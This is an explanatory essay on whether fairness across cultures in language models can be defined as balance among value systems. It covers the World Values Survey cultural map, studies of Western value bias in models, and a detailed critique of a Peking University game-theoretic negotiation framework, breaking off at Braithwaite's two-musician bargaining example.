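# Fairness across cultures in AI: whether it can be defined as balance among value systems, and the risk of assimilation

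## What fairness, balance and assimilation mean between cultures

Fairness across cultures in artificial intelligence (AI) concerns how one system should treat people whose societies disagree about values. These systems are mostly large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from enormous collections of text and write answers to users' questions. People in nearly every country ask them about work, illness, marriage and politics, and their societies judge conduct by different value systems. A value system is a set of values, with their relative importance, that a group largely shares. Two groups may both care about personal choice and duty to parents but rank them in opposite order.

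One proposal defines fairness between cultures as balance, meaning a consensus in which each side gives up about as much as the other. Researchers at Peking University built this definition into a framework for negotiation between simulated cultures. It is meant to guard against assimilation, a one-sided change that makes a minority's values or expression resemble the dominant ones. Dominant values are those of the group with the most weight in a setting, which can come from numbers, wealth, power or a large share of the text that a model learned from. "Balance" can mean at least four things, and they lead to different answers about what is fair.

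### Why a model cannot stay neutral

A user might write that her parents have chosen a husband for her and ask what she should do. Advising her either to follow her own wishes or to trust her parents takes a side in a disagreement between cultures. Even a careful list of considerations has to put one of them first, and a refusal to answer leaves her under whatever pressure she already faced. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) similarly argues that every political topic forces some position-taking and that inaction also favours a side. If so, developers can only approximate neutrality, and they have to choose which approximation to aim for.

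Much of that choice happens before any user types a question. Models first learn from text, much of it from the internet. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) points out that people in poorer countries are less likely to be online or to have writing that AI companies can easily collect. Human raters then compare answers, and developers train the model towards the ones the raters prefer. This is a common method of alignment, which means making an AI system act according to chosen goals, values or principles. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) uses the term "alignment discretion" for raters' freedom to decide which answer is better. A rater who cares most about reducing a patient's anxiety will prefer a different answer from a rater with other priorities, and many such choices add up to a ranking of principles that nobody wrote down.

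Some developers state principles in a document and train the model on them, a method called constitutional AI that the American company Anthropic uses for its Claude models. This usefully makes the defaults visible. But particular people write the document, and *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) argues that the model may take on their cultural outlook along with their principles.

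Two people who ask an AI model for a neutral account of a political topic in different languages can get different midpoints between the two sides, for no reason that anyone has traced to either culture. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write a case for, a case against and a set of neutral passages on 14 political topics in 16 languages. They then located each model's neutral passages on a line between its own two arguments. The language of the prompt, mostly in combination with the topic, accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in that neutral point, and the choice of model for only 12%. The pattern across languages did not match known cultural differences any better than chance. Part of the effect may come from how the researchers translated the prompts, and the exact wording of a request mattered more than anything else.

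### The World Values Survey and the cultural map

To tell which values a model leans toward, researchers need a record of what people in different societies value. Most use the World Values Survey, which has questioned over 450,000 people in 120 countries since 1981 (Policy Institute at King's, *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*). The survey's founder, Ronald Inglehart, and its vice-president, Christian Welzel, condensed the answers into a map with two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional values (religion, obedience to authority, conventional family norms) up to secular-rational ones. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance, gender equality and political participation.

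*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten measures that determine a country's place on the map: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, willingness to sign petitions, the importance of God, the acceptability of homosexuality and of abortion, national pride, and two indices. One index records which national goals people rank highest, and the other records which qualities they want children to learn. A statistical method called factor analysis reduces each respondent's ten measures to two scores, and the country's position is the weighted average of its respondents' scores.

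Placing a model works in much the same way. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, told each model to answer as a human being, put the ten questions to it under ten different phrasings, and ran the answers through the same calculation as the averages of 88 countries. The calculation finds the two weighted sums of the answers along which countries differ most, PC1 and PC2, and stretches them to fit the published map:

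x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38  
y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A higher x means more self-expression, and a higher y means more secular values. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored (3.66, 0.18), which is far towards self-expression and close to the middle on religion and authority.

The map is useful for measurement, but it is not neutral. World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the drift of societies towards the upper right as an "emancipatory moral progression", which is a judgement that this corner is better. The map also relies on national averages. As Zhou and colleagues note, the survey captures mainstream views in a country, so a small minority with different values barely changes the country's average.

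### How far models lean

Psychologists coined the label WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialised, Rich and Democratic) for the societies that supplied most of their research subjects. People now also use it for the societies whose values language models tend to favour. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known early result, in which five GPT models all gave answers close to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models which country to answer for improved the match for 71–81% of countries, but did not remove their default leaning.

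Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the exercise with twelve models, many of them small or a few years old, from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Ten gave enough answers for a position, and all ten, including the Chinese models, fell in the self-expressive half of the map. If training text alone explained this lean, the Chinese models should fall elsewhere. AceGPT, an Arabic-language model, had no position because it refused the question about national pride. The positions are also unstable. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, about as far as some countries lie from one another. The evidence therefore supports the general direction well, but not the coordinates of any single model. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for twenty models tested on everyday dilemmas. Scores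 shifted by more than a fifth of the scale with the framing, though the models kept roughly the same order.

More recent models can estimate another society's values fairly well when the prompt names it. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) asked four models (GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8) to estimate how adults in 40 countries would answer the survey. When the prompt named the country, the estimates were off by an average of 0.15 to 0.24 units, on a differently scaled map where the typical country lies 0.40 from the centre. When it named no country, the error was 0.49 to 0.62. Even a guess at the exact world average would miss by 0.40, so only part of that error reflects a skew in the models' default answers. Three of the four models still placed countries too far towards self-expression when the prompt named them.

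A model that knows what Nigerians value may still not advise a Nigerian accordingly. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage or a career the parents oppose, from users in ten countries. Most of the prompts stated the user's country. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared the scores with rescaled survey answers from the same country. The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers, and 1.85 points more for Nigeria. For Japan, the models made the opposite error and treated users as more group-minded than Japanese respondents are. These sizes are rough, since advice scores and answers to one survey question are not really the same kind of quantity. The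 Japanese result is still the more interesting one, because a model can fail a culture by applying an old stereotype of it as well as by ignoring it.

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 59 countries, models also simulate the opinions of people in richer and more technologically advanced countries more accurately, and that further training on preference ratings brought no systematic improvement.

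A model that matches the local survey average may not be fair, because a survey of what people value cannot establish which of those values a system should act on. Zhou and colleagues report that, among five older models, those furthest from WEIRD values were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated human rights, such as agreeing that a husband should always know where his wife is.

### Fair principles instead of true ones

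The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argued that the task is to find principles that treat people fairly and that they can accept despite their moral disagreements, rather than to identify the correct morality and build it into AI. Even if developers became very confident in one moral theory, other people would still hold different and reasonable beliefs, and a system built on that theory would impose it on them.

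Gabriel names three routes to such principles. The first is an overlapping consensus, the political philosopher John Rawls's term for agreement on political principles that each party supports from within its own doctrine. Gabriel considers human rights a promising candidate because African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions each offer grounds for them. The second, also from Rawls, is the veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be or what they will believe. The third is social choice, the theory of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Here Gabriel prefers voting and broad deliberation to a mathematical ranking.

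An obvious objection is that fairness is a moral idea too, and some doctrines value obedience to the right authority above anyone's agreement. Somebody also has to decide which views count as reasonable. The best reply is probably that people can share a sense of fair procedure without sharing a whole morality, and that a principle is at least better if the people it disadvantages can accept it. In a later talk at the University of Oxford, Gabriel emphasized justification, arguing that developers owe the people their systems affect an account of how those systems operate, and that fair processes produce suitable principles.

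The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov are less hopeful about the methods now in use. According to *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), a notice from their research group, MINT, they examined crowdsourcing, human ratings and constitutional AI, and concluded that none gives a morally controversial answer either enough justification or political legitimacy.

### Four meanings of balance

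Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how much say parents should have in a child's marriage. Culture A is at 2 and culture B is at 8, and a system has to give both the same answer.

**Equal distance from each starting position** gives 5, since each side moves three steps. This is easy to calculate, but it rewards extreme opening positions. If B had declared a position of 10, the midpoint would have been 6. It also assumes that a step is the same sacrifice for everyone.

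**Equal gains** corrects for that by comparing how much better off each side is than it would be with no agreement. Suppose A loses one unit of satisfaction for each step away from its own position, B loses two because marriage matters more in B, and each side would lose 12 units with no agreement. At 5, A gains 9 and B gains only 6. At 6, both gain 8, so 6 is the balanced answer. But the result now depends on what happens if talks fail. If A would lose only 6 units with no agreement, equal gains would move the answer from 6 to 4, two steps closer to A's position, just because A needs the agreement less.

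**Influence in proportion to numbers** treats each person, rather than each culture, as the unit. If A has five times as many people as B, the weighted average is (5 × 2 + 1 × 8) / 6 = 3. Population is only one way to weigh claims. AI-Humanity's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* applies to AI the philosopher John Broome's idea that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. On that view, a small group with a great deal at stake may deserve more influence than its share of the population would give it.

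**Agreement on shared content only** gives no number. Perhaps A and B both hold that nobody may force a marriage by violence. The system can state that and stop without either side conceding anything, but it hasn't answered the user's question. If it goes on to answer her, it relies on its default again.

Among Gabriel's routes, an overlapping consensus resembles agreement on shared content, and a simple form of social choice resembles influence by numbers. The veil of ignorance does not pick out any of the four. Someone who did not know whether she would be born into A or B might well reject 3, but she might also reject a single answer for both.

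### Assimilation and homogenisation

An answer of 3 requires A to move one step and B to move five. This is one-sided when measured by distance, and if people in B gradually adopt it, they assimilate. But 3 is also the answer that proportional influence gave. Whether a minority has received its due share or is being absorbed can therefore depend entirely on how balance is defined.

An answer of 5 avoids the one-sidedness, but if every system in use gives it, nobody who asks will hear the view at 2 or the view at 8, and both may fade. This loss of difference between groups is called homogenisation, and it can happen whether one side moves or all of them do. A balanced compromise can erase as much difference as a lopsided one, so a test that measures only whether concessions are equal will not detect the loss.

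A model can shift countries' positions in one direction without moving them closer together. Daryani and colleagues tested for both effects, measuring the second by dividing the spread of a model's country positions by the spread in the survey. A ratio of 1 means that the model keeps countries as far apart as they are in the survey. Claude's ratio was 0.65 on the traditional–secular axis and Qwen's was 0.77 on the self-expression axis, while five of the eight combinations of model and axis showed no clear narrowing. GPT-5.5 shifted countries towards self-expression without significantly reducing the distances between them. These results concern how models describe countries and are not evidence that anybody's values have changed, which would take a study of people using the systems.

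A system could answer 2 to users from A and 8 to users from B. This preserves both views but sorts people by origin. A daughter in B who privately agrees with A would get 8, and a Japanese user may get an answer that reflects Japanese values from several decades ago.

### Values without a common scale

The example assumed that positions can be placed on a number line, which is not true of every conflict. Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, which can conflict and do not reduce to one. It differs from relativism, the view that values hold only relative to a culture. A pluralist can think that filial duty and personal freedom are both real goods for everyone, and that a person who chooses one over the other loses something.

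Two values are incommensurable when no common scale can measure both. If duty and freedom are incommensurable, there may be no fact about whether B's three steps are as great a sacrifice as A's three, and so no quantities for "equal gains" to equalise. People can still choose between such values and give reasons for their choice. But they can't calculate whether a split is even, which would be the easiest way to show a doubtful party that it was.

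Anyone attempting fairness between cultures therefore has to answer three questions. Does fairness depend on distance, gains, numbers, shared content, or something else? What happens to the minority's values, in the agreed text and afterwards? And who decides which values count? In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) treats the last question as one of governance more than engineering, because a system is only ever aligned enough for some people, to the detriment of others.

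## The Peking University framework for negotiating between simulated cultures

In the Peking University framework, two language models negotiate on behalf of two countries, each set up to answer as people in its country would. They exchange principles on a disputed question, such as how much control parents should have over a child's career, until neither can find a principle that raises its own score. *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) presents the result as a fair consensus. This version dates from June 2025, and a revised one appeared at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in July 2026.

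### One agent for each of eight countries

The researchers chose one country from each of eight regions of the cultural map: China, Denmark, Iraq, Mexico, Russia, Spain, Thailand and the United States. Iraq represents the whole "African-Islamic" region, which raises the question of who may speak for a group. The researchers believed that instructions alone often fail to make a safety-trained model express a region's values, so they trained a separate version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B for each country.

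The training material came from the World Values Survey. A language model rewrote each multiple-choice question and answer as an open question with a two- or three-paragraph answer that included reasons and examples. This produced about 150,000 training examples. The survey can show that an Iraqi respondent considers God very important, but not how that person would argue for it, so the arguments that the Iraqi agent learned are a language model's guess.

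The researchers checked the agents by placing them on the cultural map, a weak test because the map uses questions from the same survey that supplied the training material. They also gave the agents a questionnaire by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, with odd results. On individualism, a scale meant to run from 0 to 100, the Iraqi agent scored 97, the Chinese one 64, the American one 50 and the Danish one −13. The researchers add the same constant to every country's score to fit the scale, so it can't change the order. The score depends on only four questions about an ideal job and may be mostly noise. Still, this was the more independent of the two tests, and its results don't support the idea that the American agent represents individualism and the Iraqi one its opposite.

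Before negotiating, each agent also receives a written description of its culture. The description of English-speaking culture lists "personal autonomy over collective conformity" among the core values, so some of the individualism in that agent's arguments probably comes from the description rather than the survey.

Using a single agent for each country also obscures any disagreement within that country. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) compared models with World Values Survey answers from ten countries and found that models often misrepresent how much people within a country agree. Some models produced no coherent national view, and others greatly exaggerated the agreement.

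### How an agent scores a principle

An agent's position on a topic is a list of weighted guidelines. Each guideline has a short statement, such as "Respect Sovereignty", a reason for it, and a longer description. The weights add up to 1 and show how much the agent emphasizes each guideline.

A utility function then scores the guidelines on three things. Consistency is high when a guideline stays close to the agent's own core principles. Acceptance is high when it is close to what the other agent holds. Novelty is low when it repeats something already on the table. Up to a scaling factor, the formula is:

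utility = 5 × consistency + 5 × acceptance + 2 × novelty

Software computes these from text similarity. It converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar content get similar lists, and then measures how close the lists are. This takes little computing power and works for any topic, but it measures agreement only roughly. A similarity score can place "Parents should choose their children's careers" close to "Parents should not choose their children's careers" because they share a topic and nearly all their words, even though they contradict each other.

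The agents' instructions don't quite match the formula. Under the instructions, an agent's core values take priority over acceptability to the other side, and a new guideline may not violate those values. The formula weights consistency and acceptance equally, so an agent can raise its score by giving up part of a core principle to bring its wording closer to the other side's.

### The negotiation loop

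The loop adapts Policy-Space Response Oracles, a method from research on programs that play games against each other. It runs as follows.

1. Each agent starts with a few guidelines of equal weight, and the software computes the utility of every pairing of one agent's guidelines with the other's.
2. The software looks for a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of weights from which neither agent could raise its own utility by changing its own weights alone.
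3. It smooths the weights, so that no guideline drops to zero.
4. Fixed rules turn the weights into sentences, because language models often misread raw numbers. Each agent presents its position in this form.
5. Each agent looks for weak points in the other's position and writes several candidate guidelines. Some attack the other position, some fill gaps and some bring in a new angle.
6. The candidate with the highest expected utility joins the agent's list if it improves on what the agent already has, and the software computes a new equilibrium.

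The loop stops when neither agent adds a guideline. On average this took between two and just over three rounds, depending on how the three components were weighted. The final weights count as the consensus.

The negotiation stops when none of the candidates the agents have written would raise their scores, whether or not the agents agree. A better principle might exist that neither model generated, and the two positions might still be far apart. Consistent with this reading, Zhang and colleagues report that agents reach consensus faster when consistency counts for more and acceptance for less. This would be strange if consensus meant real agreement, but an agent that gives most weight to keeping its current position soon runs out of improvements, which ends the loop.

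### Two worked examples

In the main example, the American and Iraqi agents negotiate over whether heads of government should publicly criticise another country's immigration policies when those policies affect their own citizens.

The American agent at first held that leaders should speak up for their citizens while respecting other nations' sovereignty. The Iraqi agent held that leaders should not criticise publicly unless the policies violate human rights or seriously harm their citizens. Both concluded that leaders should not criticise publicly. "Respect Sovereignty" had the largest weight for both, at 0.62 for the American agent and 0.61 for the Iraqi one. Zhang and colleagues take this as solid common ground, with other values such as human rights still present but secondary.

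On the question itself, though, the shared answer is the same as the Iraqi agent's opening answer. The Iraqi agent did concede something, since its explicit exception for human rights became a general remark about balancing sovereignty with rights. But a reader who saw only the opening and closing answers would probably say the American agent conceded more.

The weights also carry less information than they seem to. The smoothing step replaces each weight w with

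w′ = γ × (1/n) + (1 − γ) × w

where n is the number of guidelines and γ sets the strength of the smoothing. Suppose γ is one half and an agent with four guidelines puts all its weight on one of them. After smoothing, that guideline has 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.625, and each of the others has 0.125. The American agent's published weights are 0.62, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.13. That γ was one half is an inference from these numbers, but it also fits the American weights in the team's other full example. If it is right, the close match between 0.62 and 0.61 mostly reflects the fact that both agents had four guidelines and put nearly everything on one. Human rights remained "present" because the smoothing gives every guideline at least 0.125.

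In the other example, the agents negotiate over whether parents in societies that prize group harmony should have full control over their children's upbringing, including careers and relationships. The English-speaking agent started with all its weight on "Respect Personal Autonomy", and the African-Islamic agent with all its weight on "Respect Family Decisions". After two rounds, the English-speaking agent still had 0.67 of its weight on autonomy. The African-Islamic agent had only 0.23 on family decisions and had moved 0.60 to a new guideline about weighing cultural values together with individual freedoms.

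That looks like a one-sided concession, this time in the direction the framework was meant to prevent. The closing statements are more balanced than the weights. One says that parents should not have full control, and the other says that they should have "significant influence", tempered by the child's own aspirations. The two are compatible but differ in emphasis, and an AI model advising a daughter would still need to pick one.

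### A stable agreement can be unfair

Zhang and colleagues describe their method as having "theoretical guarantees of fairness". The theory they rely on is that of the Nash equilibrium, and it doesn't supply such a guarantee. Write W for an agent's weights and U for its utility. The weights W_A* and W_B* are an equilibrium if

U_A(W_A*, W_B*) ≥ U_A(W_A, W_B*) for every possible W_A  
U_B(W_A*, W_B*) ≥ U_B(W_A*, W_B) for every possible W_B

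The first line compares A's utility with what A could get by acting differently, and the second does the same for B, but neither compares A's utility with B's.

In a small game that illustrates the problem, cultures A and B want a shared advice service for young people, and each has to choose whether it should put the child's or the family's wishes first. If they choose differently, there is no service and both get nothing.

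| | B chooses "child first" | B chooses "family first" |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses "child first"** | A gets 5, B gets 1 | both get 0 |
| **A chooses "family first"** | both get 0 | A gets 1, B gets 5 |

If both choose "child first", B gets only 1, but switching alone would reduce that to 0, so B stays and the outcome is an equilibrium. The same is true of "family first", with the roles reversed. In each equilibrium, one culture gets five times as much as the other.

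In a third equilibrium, the parties choose at random, with A picking "child first" five times in six and B picking it one time in six. Their choices fail to match 72% of the time, so each can expect a payoff of only 5/6. These payoffs are equal, but both parties do worse than the disadvantaged party does in either of the unequal equilibria.

The equilibrium a procedure finds can depend on where it starts and who moves first. In the framework, the software updates the two agents' weights in turn, and versions of one American model write all the candidate guidelines. If that model is better at writing persuasive principles about autonomy than about family duty, the search will explore one side's options more thoroughly than the other's, and the equilibrium condition cannot correct for that. The mathematician John Nash also proposed a rule for choosing among possible agreements, the Nash bargaining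 solution, but it requires information about what each party gets if talks fail, which the framework does not use.

The framework treats the parties symmetrically by scoring both agents with the same formula. This is its best defence, and it rules out some crude kinds of bias, but it doesn't guarantee a balanced outcome. The game above is also symmetrical, and two of its three equilibria are lopsided.

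Other researchers treat fairness as separate from agreement. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2026) use social choice theory to prove fairness properties of the statements a model generates. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness"* examines whether language models reach a deal when they negotiate, and adds a measure of inequality.

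### The experiment and its scores

If theory doesn't guarantee fairness, the claim of fairness depends on the experiment. The researchers turned questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Global Attitudes Survey into 457 topics in six areas, including family roles, religion, politics and law. They kept only questions on which at least two major cultures clash over core values. This makes the test suitably hard, but it also requires a judgement about what is contested. The screening instructions give "Is democracy widely beneficial?" as an example of a question to drop, on the grounds that the whole world agrees.

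The experiment covers seven of the 28 possible pairs among the eight countries. It compares the negotiation with two simpler methods. In "consultancy", each agent answers, then revises its answer once with the other culture in mind while keeping its own core position. In "debate", the agents argue over several rounds until each endorses the other's position or the rounds run out. The table gives the average scores in per cent.

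| Pair | Acceptance: negotiation | Acceptance: debate | Acceptance: consultancy | Self-consistency: negotiation | Self-consistency: debate | Self-consistency: consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China–Iraq | 90.87 | 53.77 | 55.05 | 53.15 | 51.41 | 51.97 |
| U.S.–Iraq | 83.31 | 28.29 | 20.30 | 53.83 | 44.76 | 48.94 |
| Russia–Mexico | 84.49 | 48.11 | 49.35 | 56.38 | 56.27 | 53.50 |
| U.S.–China | 77.24 | 22.52 | 18.87 | 61.20 | 44.22 | 45.84 |
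| Denmark–Iraq | 87.02 | 53.48 | 47.66 | 55.67 | 47.76 | 47.67 |
| Spain–Thailand | 85.60 | 45.64 | 45.75 | 53.68 | 56.84 | 53.71 |
| U.S.–Thailand | 78.62 | 35.24 | 35.11 | 61.11 | 48.71 | 48.67 |
| Average | 83.88 | 41.00 | 38.87 | 56.43 | 50.00 | 50.04 |

The acceptance result looks overwhelming, at 83.88% against 41.00% for debate and 38.87% for consultancy. The score uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text. For each topic, the software measures how surprising agent A finds B's response and how surprising B finds A's, and takes the difference between the two:

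gap = | A's perplexity for B's text − B's perplexity for A's text |  
ratio = gap at the end / gap at the start

A topic counts as accepted if its ratio is below 1, and the score is the share of topics accepted. Low ratios are good and raise the score, so higher scores in the table are better, although the formula for the ratio can suggest the opposite at first.

The gap is a flawed measure because it compares the two agents' perplexities but ignores how high they are. Suppose the perplexities start at 20 and 12 and end at 30 and 29. Each agent now finds the other's text harder to predict, but the topic counts as accepted because the gap has shrunk from 8 to 1. If the perplexities had instead fallen to 10 and 1, both texts would have become much more predictable, but the topic would have failed because the gap had grown to 9. A tiny reduction in the gap also counts as much as a large one.

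Even a better version of the score would measure only resemblance. The negotiating agents earn utility by writing text similar to the other side's, and the agents in the two simpler methods don't, so the negotiators' texts predictably match more closely. This doesn't show whether Iraqis or Americans would endorse the outcome. People who have argued about abortion for years, for example, can often predict their opponents' next sentence without accepting it.

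### Whether the agents kept their values

The self-consistency score is meant to show that the agents reached agreement without abandoning their values. It uses ten basic values identified by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including tradition, security, achievement and self-direction. A coder marks each response as supporting (+1), opposing (−1) or neutral (0) on each value. The score is the share of the ten marks that are the same in the first and last responses.

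The negotiation scored 56.43%, which means that more than four in ten of the coded values changed, a lot for a method that is supposed to preserve core values. The score is hard to interpret because consultancy scored 50%, although agents that hardly move should score close to 100%. The paper describes consultancy as a method in which agents stick to their original positions and make little progress. In its example, the American agent answers yes before and after, while the Iraqi agent answers no both times.

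So the measure is probably picking up something other than changes of position, possibly length. In the published consultancy example, the American agent's first response runs to several paragraphs and its last to three sentences. A shorter text touches on fewer values, so marks of +1 can become 0 even when the agent's view hasn't changed. Coding a response and a short summary of it would show how high the score can go with no change of view. Without that comparison, a six-point lead could mean that negotiation protects values better or that it produces closing statements that mention more values.

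The results for individual pairs are more informative than the average. In the three pairs that include the United States, negotiation averaged 58.7% and debate 45.9%. In the other four, negotiation averaged 54.7% and debate 53.1%, and for Spain and Thailand debate did better. If the measure captures anything real, negotiation's advantage comes almost entirely from the pairs that include the United States. This fits the researchers' claim that their method protects against a pull towards American values. But each pair has only one score, so a pair in which one side kept 80% of its values and the other kept 33% would score about the same as a pair in which both kept 56%, even though the first outcome is much closer to assimilation.

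### The fairness diagonal

To show how balanced the outcomes are, the researchers plot the outcome of each topic between the United States and Thailand as a point. The horizontal axis gives its distance from the American starting position, and the vertical axis its distance from the Thai one. Points on the diagonal, which the researchers call the fairness diagonal, are equally far from both. The negotiated outcomes lie near this line, while consultancy outcomes stay near the starting positions and debate outcomes drift towards the American side.

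This measure treats balance as equal distance from each starting position, using distance between texts instead of steps on a scale. It has the weaknesses of that definition, and it can also give a good score to a text that may have nothing to do with either position. If the two starting texts are 10 units apart, a true midpoint is 5 units from each, but a text 20 units from each is also on the diagonal. A vague statement about mutual respect could do well on this test, as could a statement that both cultures dislike equally. Being on the diagonal shows that neither side was favoured in the distance measured. To show that something of each side survived, the researchers would also need to compare the distances with half the gap between the starting texts.

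### Drift towards the American position in debates

The debate results are useful regardless of the merits of the negotiation. In the immigration example, the Iraqi agent began the debate strongly disagreeing with public criticism and ended by answering yes. Zhang and colleagues observe that the minority culture's view gradually shifts towards the WEIRD one, and they attribute this to the text the underlying model learned from. Further training on Iraqi survey answers shapes the agent's views, but debate seems to weaken the effect of that training.

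The example is slightly less dramatic on a close reading. The Iraqi agent finally answers that leaders should criticise publicly, "but this should be done through diplomatic channels", which is more or less what it recommended at the start. Because its yes-or-no answer changed more than its recommendation, a text-based measure would probably show a larger concession than an Iraqi diplomat would see.

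The explanation is plausible but not yet established, because all eight agents are versions of one model and were not compared with agents built on a model trained mainly on, say, Arabic text. Even that comparison might show little, since the Chinese models that Nguyen and Ahmad tested also leaned towards self-expression.

There is also evidence that simulated cultures generally agree more than real ones do. In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built groups of five agents to represent Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand, and had them answer 223 questions from the World Values Survey. They measured how far apart the answers were on a scale from 0 to 100. The most common human answers in the five countries were 44.07 apart on average. None of the 18 models tested reproduced that much difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest at 36.12, while GPT-5.4 reached only 25.06.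 Llama 3.3 70B, the model behind the Peking University agents, reached 33.21, though Xu and colleagues only gave it instructions and did not train it further.

When the agents could see one another's answers before giving their own, their answers became more alike, even though the agents on average matched their own countries slightly better. More rounds did not restore the lost differences. This homogenisation can happen without an American agent in the group. Xu and colleagues also found almost no relationship between how well the agents matched their countries and how much they differed from each other (a correlation of −0.12). A developer who checks each agent against its own country's survey data could therefore miss the problem completely.

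This suggests that agents in the Peking University framework may agree too easily. If simulated countries have more similar values than real ones, and those values become even more similar when the agents interact, some of the consensus is an artifact of the simulation.

Debate between models does not have to lead to assimilation. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as a way to adapt answers to different cultural contexts. Debating what a culture's norms are has a different goal from debating until both sides endorse a common position. Assimilation may result from the pressure to agree rather than from debate itself.

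### Training models on the negotiated answers

The researchers also used the negotiations to train the agents. They paired earlier responses with later ones that were easier for both sides to accept, and trained the agents to prefer the later ones. When they placed the agents on the cultural map again, the two parties to a negotiation had moved closer together, which the researchers describe as a more balanced and moderate orientation.

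But both agents had also moved towards the traditional end of the map, which meeting at a midpoint can't explain. If one agent starts at −1 on the traditional–secular axis and the other at +1, meeting in the middle moves the first up and the second down. Here both moved down, so the more traditional agent ended up more traditional than it started. This is not assimilation to WEIRD values, and someone worried only about Western dominance might welcome it, but the two sides didn't concede equally either. One possible reason is that both sides can easily agree to principles such as respecting sovereignty, family and harmony, while principles about personal freedom tend to divide them. If so, looking for wording that both accept would push agreements towards traditional values, whatever the two parties wanted.

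The revised version, *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), reports larger effects. Training several models on negotiation data reduced cultural distances by 95.53% in the best case. If this is the distance between two agents on the map, as in the 2025 experiment, agents that started 2 units apart would finish 0.09 apart, with almost none of their original difference preserved. The researchers count the reduction as a success because they aim to reconcile populations, but it would be a failure for a developer who wanted a Thai user and an American user each to recognise their own values in a model's answers.

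The revised version also adds large-scale human studies and reports that the negotiated consensus is of higher quality and more balanced than the alternatives. This is the right kind of evidence to add, because people can judge the position itself, while a similarity score can only compare texts. How much it proves about fairness depends on who the people are and what they judge. Raters who find a statement even-handed have assessed its tone. If Thai and American participants each accepted the statement as a rule for themselves, that would provide the endorsement missing from the acceptance score, but they might well reject statements that outside raters call balanced.

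### The researchers' case and the limits they acknowledge

The researchers explain the fairness of the outcome more by what the agents concede than by equilibrium. Drawing on the idea of an overlapping consensus, they argue that the agents find a principle both already hold to some degree, give it top priority and treat their other commitments as secondary. Each side keeps its core values and gives way on things that matter less to it. The researchers argue that this neither lets one culture's values win nor averages the two positions.

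Good human negotiators do something like this, and it would explain why an outcome might be fair without being a midpoint. But it requires knowing which values are core, and the agents' behaviour in the two published negotiations doesn't fit it very well. In the negotiation about parents, the African-Islamic agent started with "Respect Family Decisions" as its only guideline. It is hard to see that guideline as secondary, yet it lost three quarters of its weight.

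The researchers acknowledge several limits. The framework handles only two parties, while most real disputes about global AI systems involve many. With three or more, two agents could settle on a principle that suits them both and leave the third to accept it or stay out. The survey data also date mostly from 2017 to 2021, and values change, so an agent trained on them will keep representing the values that people in Iraq or Thailand held in those years.

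They also warn that the system might accidentally reinforce dominant viewpoints, and that someone could deliberately use automated negotiation to favour a majority and silence minorities. They recommend fairness reviews, more inclusive data and transparent oversight. The warning is serious because labelling the output a fair consensus gives it an authority that an ordinary chatbot answer doesn't have. A government could choose the two parties, write the description of each culture and then present the equilibrium as their agreement, without asking anyone from either culture.

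## Braithwaite's two musicians and the fairness of bargains between unequal parties

In most real bargains, a party that can live comfortably without an agreement can hold out for better terms. The Peking University framework does not account for this advantage. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1950s about whether a fair agreement should reflect it, and much of their debate has been about an example of two neighbours who play music.

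### The pianist and the trumpeter

In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, the Cambridge philosopher R. B. Braithwaite (1955) imagined two bachelors in adjoining flats. Luke plays classical piano, and Matthew improvises jazz on the trumpet. Each can hear the other, neither can move out or legally stop the noise, and both can play only from nine to ten in the evening. Braithwaite looked for a division of the evenings that would give the two men as much satisfaction as possible and still be fair.

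| | Luke's satisfaction | Matthew's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Only Luke plays | 7 | 3 |
| Only Matthew plays | 4 | 10 |
| Neither plays | 2 | 1 |
| Both play | 1 | 2 |

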